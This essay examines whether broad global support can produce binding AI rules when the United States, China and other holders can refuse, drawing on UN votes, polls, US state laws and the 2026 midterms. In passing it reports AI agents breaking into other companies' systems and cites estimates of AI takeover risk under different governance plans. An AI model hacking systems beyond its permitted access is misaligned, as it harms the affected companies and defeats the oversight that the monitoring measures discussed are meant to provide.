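# Is global political will enough to govern AI when a few powers can refuse?

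## The question and the argument that political will is not enough

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states, international organisations and firms to agree on rules for AI that hold beyond a single country. Many such efforts exist on paper. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory of regulatory initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, which counts 166 by international organisations and 154 by national authorities. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), most such efforts go no further than transparency, sorting systems by risk or voluntary restraint. Few would limit what the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, can do, or how armies use AI.

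People who want binding rules on AI often say that what's missing is political will. They assume that governments could have such rules if enough of them wanted them strongly enough. A rival view is that the states that have the technology can refuse any rule they dislike, however much others want it.

Autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, show how hard it is to turn broad support into binding rules. On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a United Nations (UN) General Assembly resolution urging negotiations on rules for such weapons, and five voted against, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. Three weeks later, a conference in Geneva, where decisions needed the consent of every participating state, ended with two more years of discussion and no decision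 to negotiate a binding treaty.

### How the UN and treaty conferences decide

The two results came from different decision rules. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, and a resolution passes by majority (two-thirds of those voting, on important questions). The resolution is a formal statement of opinion. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023), reporting on an earlier vote about the same weapons, noted that only Security Council resolutions are binding.

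A substantive decision needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. This is a formal veto, meaning that the institution's own rules let one member stop a decision. The United States and Russia both opposed the October resolution, so a similar binding Council resolution has no prospect of passing while they hold that position.

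The treaty conference in Geneva brought together the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which makes decisions by consensus. Under this rule, a decision passes unless a participating state objects, so a state can let through a text it dislikes by staying silent, but any one state can also block it. The Associated Press, in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), carried by WFTV, drew the usual conclusion that any deal is likely to be reduced to the lowest common denominator.

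The consensus rule is only part of the problem, because a treaty binds just the states that join it. A willing majority is free to write a treaty elsewhere, and some observers in Geneva want that, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). But a majority vote on the wording of a ban would not make the United States or Russia a party to it.

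### What political will means

Inaction is often blamed on a "lack of political will", but people who give this explanation seldom say what having political will would look like. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) gives the most usable definition. It defines political will as the extent of committed support among key decision-makers for a particular solution to a particular problem, and splits it into four components.

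Political will requires a sufficient set of decision-makers, which includes those who must approve the policy, those who must not block it, and those who will carry it out. Post and colleagues draw on the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose theory of "veto players" starts by identifying the actors who must agree to a change or be indifferent to it. In a dictatorship, the set may be close to one person. In the American health-care reform of 2009 and 2010, which Post and colleagues use as an example, it consisted of the president, a majority of the House of Representatives and, for much of the process, 60 senators, because a minority in the Senate can prolong debate until 60 members vote to end it.

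These decision-makers must also share an understanding of the problem and have put it on the formal agenda, the list of matters they have accepted for serious consideration. People who see the American prison at Guantánamo Bay as a response to terrorism will not support the same policy as people who see it as a human rights problem, however determined they all are. The same is true of a government that sees autonomous weapons as a danger to civilians and one that sees them as a way to spare its own soldiers.

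Commitment is the third component and the hardest to observe, since politicians have good reasons to pretend they are committed. The last is a solution that the decision-makers agree on and that might work. Post and colleagues include this to rule out common ways of only appearing to act, such as passing a law without a budget, setting up an anti-corruption agency without powers, or studying an issue indefinitely.

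Several related things are often called political will. Awareness is knowing that a risk exists and roughly how large it is, and a minister can have that and do nothing. Public support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a measure. They may not care very much, and they do not make the decision. Even "public will" means more than public support. *Defining Public Will* (Raile, Raile and colleagues, 2014) warns against equating it with majority opinion, because it also requires the resolve to keep up collective action.

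State capacity, the ability to carry out and police a rule, is harder to classify. Post and colleagues count it as part of political will, because a government that passes a law and then underfunds it probably never meant it. That is sensible when one suspects a ploy, but it confuses the question of whether will is enough. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that regulators mostly lack the computing resources to test frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers tell them. A government in that position can be sincere but lack the means to act, so it seems better to treat capacity separately from will.

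If the sufficient set includes everyone able to block a rule, political will for a global rule exists only once the potential blockers support it. The claim that "global political will is not enough" is then close to a contradiction, because will on that scale would already include Washington, Moscow and Beijing. The claim makes sense only if "global will" means, more loosely, that a great many people or governments are in favour.

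### Three ways to count

The level of support depends on what one counts. Counted by state, 163 of 193 UN members is 84 per cent, but the share falls for more demanding proposals. In its account of the Geneva conference, Cyprus Mail reported that around 100 states, or 52 per cent, wanted legally binding rules. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch put the number in favour of moving to treaty negotiations at 76, or 39 per cent of UN members. However, 70 of those 76 were parties to the CCW, which made them a majority of the 128 states that would have to decide.

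These counts can all be right. States vote more readily for texts that commit them to less, and sponsors know this. The Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons won 166 votes, three more than its successor in 2026. The 2024 text contained no mandate for treaty talks because a few states, above all the United States, fought one, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) recounts. A large majority may therefore partly reflect how much the drafters conceded to get it.

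Weighting the October vote by population gives a different result. Under one vote per state, Tuvalu, with some ten thousand inhabitants, counts as much as India. The five opponents govern roughly 6 or 7 per cent of humanity, and China, which abstained, has about a sixth. The governments that voted yes therefore represent at most three-quarters of the world's people. These figures still reflect the positions of governments, and measuring public support requires polls.

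The third way is to count by capability. A holder is a state whose forces or firms have the capability that a rule would restrict. On autonomous weapons, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the resolution and China abstained, so the 84 per cent leaves out several of the most important holders. Capability is even more concentrated in frontier AI, where Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world. This count has no agreed unit, so nobody can say what percentage of autonomous weapons capability belongs to states that voted yes. It is still the most important count for judging whether a rule would change what armies and laboratories do.

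### The charge of circularity

Critics have long complained that political will explains nothing. Linn Hammergren, in a 1998 report for the American aid agency USAID, called it "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon" and observed that people define it only by its absence. The British government note *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will* takes up her point and quotes Marquette, who later compared the phrase to "a resigned shrug to end a difficult conversation". Oxfam's *Why demanding ‘political will’ is lazy and unproductive* makes a similar criticism of development work, comparing the phrase with "good governance", another formula that people use instead of political analysis.

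States have agreed no treaty. An observer who infers from this that they lack the will, and then cites the lack of will to explain why there is no treaty, is reasoning in a circle. No evidence could count against such an explanation. The rival account, that great powers can block a rule, risks the same circularity, though its supporters tend to notice this less. If the only evidence that a great power could block a rule is that no rule exists, then citing its power doesn't explain why there is no rule.

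The remedy is to measure political will before the outcome and independently of it. Post and colleagues suggest checking whether decision-makers describe the problem in similar terms, whether they have assigned analysts and money to it, and how much support they would lose among voters or allies if they went back on what they have said. They also ask whether the proposal includes sanctions and whether the officials who would have to apply it support it. For an AI treaty, this would mean examining each government's budget, domestic law and orders to its own armed forces before negotiations open. Halting one of its own weapons programmes would be strong evidence of a government's will, while voting for a non-binding resolution is weak evidence because the government gives up almost nothing by doing so.

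Measured this way, the thesis could turn out to be wrong. If the holders scored high on commitment and there was still no agreement, the obstacle would have to be something other than will, perhaps that none of them could trust the others to comply. The British note leans towards this kind of explanation and recommends treating inaction as a collective action problem, in which each party holds back because it cannot count on the rest. If the holders scored low while other states scored high, will would indeed be lacking, but only in a handful of governments.

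A narrower definition also avoids part of the trouble. *Understanding 'Political Will'*, an appendix published on a British government site, defines political will as one individual actor's determination to bring about a desired outcome. This makes will easier to assess, because researchers can study a president's conduct without waiting for a treaty. But one actor's determination does not amount to global will. Post and colleagues reject the approach for this reason, arguing that a private citizen's resolve changes no policy unless that citizen is a dictator.

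Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, tend to treat political will as a matter of degree. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research has graded plans by how much political will is behind them. Plan D resembles the present, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to get safety measures adopted. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement, with real enforcement and a slowdown in development. He tentatively estimated the risk of AI takeover at 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. He now expects a smaller reduction, to about 19 per cent, and says that much depends on how well people carry out the plan.

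This grading helps researchers plan which measures to prepare for each scenario. But the best grade already assumes the agreement. Greenblatt's numbers are estimates of what political will would achieve if the leading powers had it. They don't show whether political will in Brazil or Austria can create it in the United States and China.

### The argument in five premises

The case that will is not enough can be put as follows.

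1. Concern about dangerous uses of AI, and support for rules on them, are widespread.
2. Rules reduce the risk only if they bind the holders.
3. The holders can refuse.
4. They refuse from interest, not from ignorance.
5. More concern elsewhere does not change that interest.

So more global will alone will not produce effective rules.

The conclusion would follow even without the claim that concern is widespread. That claim serves as a reply to anyone who thinks the campaign merely needs a few more supporters. It is also open to doubt, and support can be weak even where it is broad. Wilkinson and colleagues describe AI as still a peripheral concern for decision-makers, and they report that middle powers, anxious about losing access to the technology, have less appetite for strict rules than one might expect.

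When only a few powers hold a technology, rules must bind them to be effective, nearly by definition. This claim is weaker for a technology that spreads. Autonomous weapons are fairly cheap to make, and campaigners fear that they will multiply quickly, Excélsior reports. A treaty among states that do not yet have such weapons could keep some of them from acquiring any, which would help even if the states that already have them stayed out. This exception is smaller for frontier AI, where so much of the spending comes from two countries.

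Few people dispute that states that have a technology can refuse limits on it, since this follows from how treaties work. Why they refuse is harder to establish. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the common view that states which have acquired a military technology do not like to be constrained. This is a plausible explanation of how they vote, but it is an inference about motive. A government can also act from both interest and ignorance, wanting an advantage while misjudging its downsides.

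The best recent statement of the argument is a paper by Rowan Wilkinson, Alex Krasodomski, Isabella Wilkinson and Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval, published on 30 March 2026 by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They argue that international AI governance has failed so far "not due to a lack of foresight" but because the political economy of AI makes coordination close to impossible. In their account, the United States has no incentive to accept limits through an international agreement, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses. They say China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to its training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They conclude that better summits and clearer principles will not remove this conflict of interest.

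The remedy Wilkinson and colleagues propose fits this diagnosis less well than they suggest. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system, because a crisis can "weaken vetoes" and generate political will. Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, after which states concluded binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tension had previously blocked. But the same powers still had their reactors after Chernobyl and could still have refused. They had changed their view of the consequences of refusing. Wilkinson and colleagues also write that people still poorly understand the harm failed AI governance would do, and that the diplomats who would have to negotiate an agreement are largely unaware of what AI implies. Both claims about awareness are hard to reconcile with the view that ignorance plays little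 part in the deadlock.

### The case for will

The opposing view is strongest here, because a state's interest is a judgement that particular people make about consequences, and they can revise it. If the leaders of the United States and China came to believe that an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster for their own countries, each would prefer restraint, provided that the other restrained itself too. Tallberg and colleagues make a milder version of this argument. They say that states fear lighter rules will give their competitors an edge, which pushes everyone's standards down, so a level playing field could be in the interest of all parties. On this view, the refusals of 2026 reflect what the holders believed in 2026, and persuasion, evidence or a serious scare could change those beliefs.

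Persuasion can also begin outside the holders' own governments. Allies, customers and suppliers can all make refusal less attractive. Someone with this view can accept that the holders are able to refuse, and even that they do so out of self-interest, but still think outsiders can change what is in the holders' interest.

The reply is that Chernobyl was an easy case. Making reactors safer took some money and caused a nuclear state some embarrassment, but it did not give up any advantage over its rivals. A limit on frontier AI or autonomous weapons would require the powers that have them to give up what they are competing for. A leader might fully believe in the danger and still think it worse to come second. Whether AI resembles reactor safety or an arms race is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one use of AI to another.

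Part of the dispute is only about words. A condition is necessary if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. In the American health-care case, a simple majority of senators was necessary to pass a law but not sufficient while opponents could prolong the debate. After the Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in a special election, the House passed the bill that the Senate had already approved, and the Senate made the agreed corrections through a budget procedure that required only a simple majority. Political will was enough once the Democrats found a way to use a different rule.

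Political will can be necessary without being sufficient, so an advocate who says that nothing will happen without it and a sceptic who says that it is not enough can both be right. They probably are both right about the holders, because no rule can bind the United States or China against their will, and even if both were willing, they would still need a way to check on each other. The remaining dispute is whether will outside the holders contributes anything. The argument is most open to challenge here, on premise 5, that more concern elsewhere leaves the holders' interest unchanged.

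Another weakness of the argument is that "elsewhere" leaves out the people who live in the holder states. Americans are part of world opinion, and they also choose the government that can refuse. Post and colleagues think that regular, free elections tie public opinion to political will, though imperfectly, because constituents do not always know or communicate what they want and do not all want the same thing. They add that under authoritarian governments, agreement between the public and its rulers sometimes comes from the top down.

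## Whether public concern about AI becomes government policy

Surveys show that concern about AI is widespread, although most people are less alarmed than campaigners are. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries, about 28,000 of them outside the United States and several thousand inside it, on whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares were 34 per cent more concerned, 16 per cent more excited and 42 per cent equally both. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to 50 per cent in the United States and Italy. Because the question was about daily life, respondents may have been thinking of their jobs or of a bad chatbot, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think about autonomous weapons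 or a loss of control over AI.

More people support regulating AI than are concerned about it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed some 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Seventy per cent thought regulation was necessary, and about three-quarters wanted international laws. Polls on other global problems, including a worldwide survey on climate action, have found similar results. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, found that most people want countries to cooperate on common threats even if that means compromising on some national interests.

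People who want AI regulation do not all want the same thing. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked people in several countries which three aspects of life it should protect, and human rights came first in every country, ahead of economic well-being and national security. A person worried about a biased hiring program can get what she wants from her own parliament without a treaty, and she may prefer that. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI and 53 per cent trusted the European Union, but only 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compiles surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that trust in one's own government to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe.

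The evidence from China is thinner. Pew did not poll there, but Gillespie and colleagues did, as does the polling company Ipsos. In 2024, Ipsos found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. However, online panels in China over-represent educated city-dwellers, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. People can also like AI and still want it regulated, so the 83 per cent figure does not show opposition to rules.

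Most of the good data on whether people want to slow AI down are American. In a poll of 2,000 American adults commissioned in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, put milder questions to about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. Of these, 97 per cent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Asked to choose between keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly and developing AI quickly even with fewer rules, 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

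Support fell by 17 points when the question mentioned a drawback, but a very large majority remained. That drawback was mild, though. Gallup did not ask whether people would accept slower development if China overtook the United States, which is the drawback American officials usually have in mind. In the same survey, about four in five said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Many Americans therefore want both restraint and the lead, and a pollster can find majority support for either.

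### How much people care

Public support for governing AI counts for little if people don't consider the issue when they vote. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. AI hardly figured in politics a few years ago, but just over a third of respondents put its development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalry.

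In American polls from the 2026 midterm elections, the measured importance of AI depended on how the question was asked. In October, NBC News asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country, and 3 per cent chose AI data centres, the large computing facilities on which AI systems run. On election day, NBC's exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the two results are consistent, because many people dislike data centres for raising electricity prices and would call that a cost-of-living issue. A simpler explanation is that the first question made voters choose between issues, while the second let them call AI a major factor without ranking it against others. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*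 (2026) reports a similar result from the network's own exit poll, in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

### From opinion to law

Voters can remove politicians who ignore them, and politicians who expect this change their positions beforehand. Both work better when the parties differ on the issue. Parties offer policies as a package, so a voter who wants AI rules must also accept a party's positions on taxes and immigration. Between elections, organised groups have the advantage because they can follow a bill line by line and pay lobbyists to discuss it with legislators.

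Someone must also get the issue onto the formal agenda, which can happen with little help from the public. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how AI researchers and campaigners put autonomous weapons on the agenda. States agreed to discuss the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2013, the year the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, and some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers later signed an open letter about them. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it. Belfield attributes successes like these partly to the shortage of AI specialists, which gave them bargaining power that ordinary citizens lack. He also notes that experts are most persuasive early on, before the terms of a debate are settled.

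*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known test of whether ordinary citizens' opinions affect American policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample whether it favoured a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and compiled an index of the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. They then checked whether the government had adopted the change within four years.

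Each of the three measures predicted policy on its own. With each predictor scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the affluent kept 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Citizens still often get what they want, in cases where richer people want it too.

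Middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same policies. Their preferences correlated at 0.78 in Gilens and Page's data, which makes it hard for any model to separate the two groups' influence. Gilens and Page's own model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same 1,779 policy questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich had only a slight advantage, getting their way 53 per cent of the time to the middle's 47 per cent. Gilens has replied that people who win only because the rich agree with them have no power of their own. That is a fair objection, but it concerns the quality of democracy more than which laws will pass.

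The 2014 paper also found that American government resists change of any kind, a finding that survives this dispute and matters more for AI. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it within four years only about 43 per cent of the time. On this record, the 80 per cent support Gallup found for AI safety rules would give them somewhat less than an even chance. That estimate applies only to domestic policy, and the chance is lower if organised industry opposes the change.

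The public has even less influence over foreign policy. *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page, 2005) compared the views of American officials with those of business leaders, experts, trade unions and the public over almost three decades. Officials' views most closely tracked those of internationally oriented business leaders, followed by those of experts, while the public had little or no apparent effect. But *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) found a strong effect in an experiment on members of Israel's parliament. The experiment presented them with a hypothetical crisis and varied how much the public supported a military strike. They were markedly more willing to use force when the public was in favour.

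The two results are compatible if public opinion constrains leaders mainly on decisions that voters will notice and remember. Voters notice and remember wars, and a mass movement can occasionally draw similar attention to arms control, as the American nuclear freeze campaign did in the early 1980s. The inspection rules in an AI treaty will probably not get that attention.

### State laws and company backing

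The United States since 2025 is a test case for whether public concern about AI becomes policy in a power that can refuse global governance. Support for AI rules is high, elections are frequent, and both state and federal governments can legislate. The states have done most of the legislating. The best-known state laws on frontier AI safety are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

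California has tried twice to regulate large AI developers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut a model down. Polls commissioned by supporters showed majorities in favour, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, written by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is a million dollars per violation, which is trivial for these companies, and the law does not ban any model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, endorsed it. Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the fight over the bill divided the industry.

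New York's law was also weakened. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027. Company resistance is a much better explanation for the weaker final versions than public opinion, which had not shifted against AI rules in the meantime.

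States have also legislated against the industry's wishes. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law, one of the country's strictest, with one based on giving people notice. It did so after Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued, but before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

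These cases suggest that public support helps explain why states keep passing AI laws, and that company backing explains what the laws contain. There are too few cases to be sure, and legislators may have had other reasons. But SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went before the same legislature and governor, a year apart. The main differences were how much each bill required and which companies objected.

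### Federal resistance and the White House Accord

At the federal level, the debate has mostly been about whether states may regulate AI at all. In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The industry wanted this moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, since several senators had supported the moratorium until it was clearly going to fail. Republican governors had also objected to it, so the vote was partly a defence of states' rights.

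Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported another attempt in November 2025 to block states from enforcing their AI laws. It also failed, and in December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A year after the December order, Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws or sets general safety rules for frontier AI.

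The federal government produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and calls from some AI developers to slow down. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

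The one-page text calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Nobody can enforce the text in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

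The Accord is hard to attribute to public opinion. Voters who told Gallup they wanted safety rules presumably did not mean rules that companies apply to themselves. The Accord also has no sanction and no public body to carry it out, so by the definition of political will that Post and colleagues use, it comes close to a mere appearance of action. Its defenders can fairly reply that outside audits are better than none, and that the text allows for the measures to be made law later.

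### The midterm elections of November 2026

Five weeks after the Accord, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line stances against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, most of them local, and restricted the facilities in 39 or 40 of them (counts differ). Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* gives these results less weight, noting that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

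The AI industry's election spending had poor results. AI companies and investors had funded super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that these committees spent 79 million dollars across 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and is funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First (unrelated to the British pollster), is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent 4.8 million dollars supporting a Republican senator. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

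This evidence has limits. Republicans were unpopular for many reasons, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points to strong national headwinds as well as the repudiation of Silicon Valley's donors. Reason found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because by then nearly every candidate opposed them. Curi reported that both super PAC networks mostly kept AI out of their own television and digital advertisements, so voters in those races seldom heard the argument. Super PAC spending also does not always fail. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than 8 million dollars against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and he lost despite some 15 million from Public First, although the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

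Voters also opposed something different from what an AI treaty would regulate. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own community, including 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Opponents were more likely to intend to vote Democratic even after controlling for party and ideology, though a correlation in one survey cannot show that the issue changed how people voted.

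The first bill to move forward fits these priorities. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters had a specific complaint, both parties responded to it, and protecting household bills does not weaken the United States in its competition with China.

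Safety legislation is moving more slowly, but the election has changed its content. In July, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues add that she wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The revision is probably the election's clearest effect on AI safety policy so far, though it is still only an outline.

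Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president willing to negotiate it.

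## What structural power asymmetry is and the kinds of veto it gives

The third premise of the argument is that states which have a technology can refuse limits on it. This power to refuse doesn't fit the everyday idea of power well, in which one actor makes another do something. Germany used the everyday kind in 1940, when it got neutral Sweden to let German troops cross its territory. The United States, by contrast, doesn't make anyone do anything when it stays out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

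Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, offered a better starting point in the late 1980s. She distinguished this everyday, relational power from structural power, which she defined as "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). A state with structural power seldom needs to threaten anyone, because it sets the conditions under which others choose, making some options easy and others very difficult. Strange traced this power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, proposes a fifth source, compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. Compute fits well enough under production, so a separate category may be unnecessary, but Ereli is right that armies, banks and researchers increasingly depend on it.

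Structural power asymmetry is a lasting inequality in capability and position that lets some states set or refuse terms that others must accept. Capability is what a state's own forces and firms can do, and position is its place in the networks others rely on. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so the country's position is much stronger than its capability.

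### Four forms of power

Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, classify power by whether it works through what actors do to each other or through the relations that make them the kind of actors they are, and by whether the connection between them is direct or diffuse. This gives four forms of power, and AI has examples of each.

Compulsory power is direct control of one actor by another. The United States used it in October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Institutional power works indirectly, through rules and procedures. Barnett and Duvall describe long-standing institutions as "frozen configurations of privilege and bias". For example, the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is older than the debate about autonomous weapons, and it lets the United States or Russia keep treaty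 negotiations off the agenda.

Their concept of structural power is narrower than Strange's. It exists where two positions define each other, as those of master and slave do, and each position brings its own capacities and interests. A government that can only rent computing power from foreign companies has this kind of relation with its supplier, and may come to see keeping the supplier content as its own interest. That would help explain Wilkinson and colleagues' finding that middle powers anxious about access to AI are less keen on strict rules. Productive power, the most diffuse form, consists of shared ideas about what is normal or possible. For example, officials who accept that there is an AI "race" tend to see slowing down as losing.

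Barnett and Duvall discuss much of Strange's argument about American dominance under the heading of institutional power, which can easily confuse readers who move between the two theories. Strange's wider definition of structural power is more useful here because a state's ability to refuse a rule depends on both its own resources and the rules of the forum.

Barnett and Duvall count shaming as power, but not persuasion that people accept freely. A campaign that convinced the US government that AI is dangerous would therefore change only how the government used its power and leave the asymmetry in place. As an example of successful shaming, they write that activists pressed the Clinton administration into signing the treaty against landmines, but the United States never signed it.

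### Going it alone and controlling the hubs

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that states can join an international agreement even when it leaves them worse off, contrary to the common assumption that they join because they benefit. He explains this by "go-it-alone power", the ability of some states to proceed without the rest and so change what the rest can choose. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2004) applies the idea to European monetary cooperation, whose founders could remove the old status quo as an option. The other governments then had to choose between joining the new system and staying outside it, and either choice could leave them worse off than before.

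Suppose the United States and its chipmaking allies agreed to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept their inspections. Brazil might prefer today's market but sign anyway because that market would no longer exist. Its signature would show only that Brazil preferred joining to going without chips.

Gruber also attributes extra bargaining power to the states that mind least if there is no agreement, because everyone knows they can walk away from the talks. The 163 states that voted for the October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons have much less of this power. If they signed a treaty among themselves, the United States could still build and use the weapons, although it might lose some customers and goodwill.

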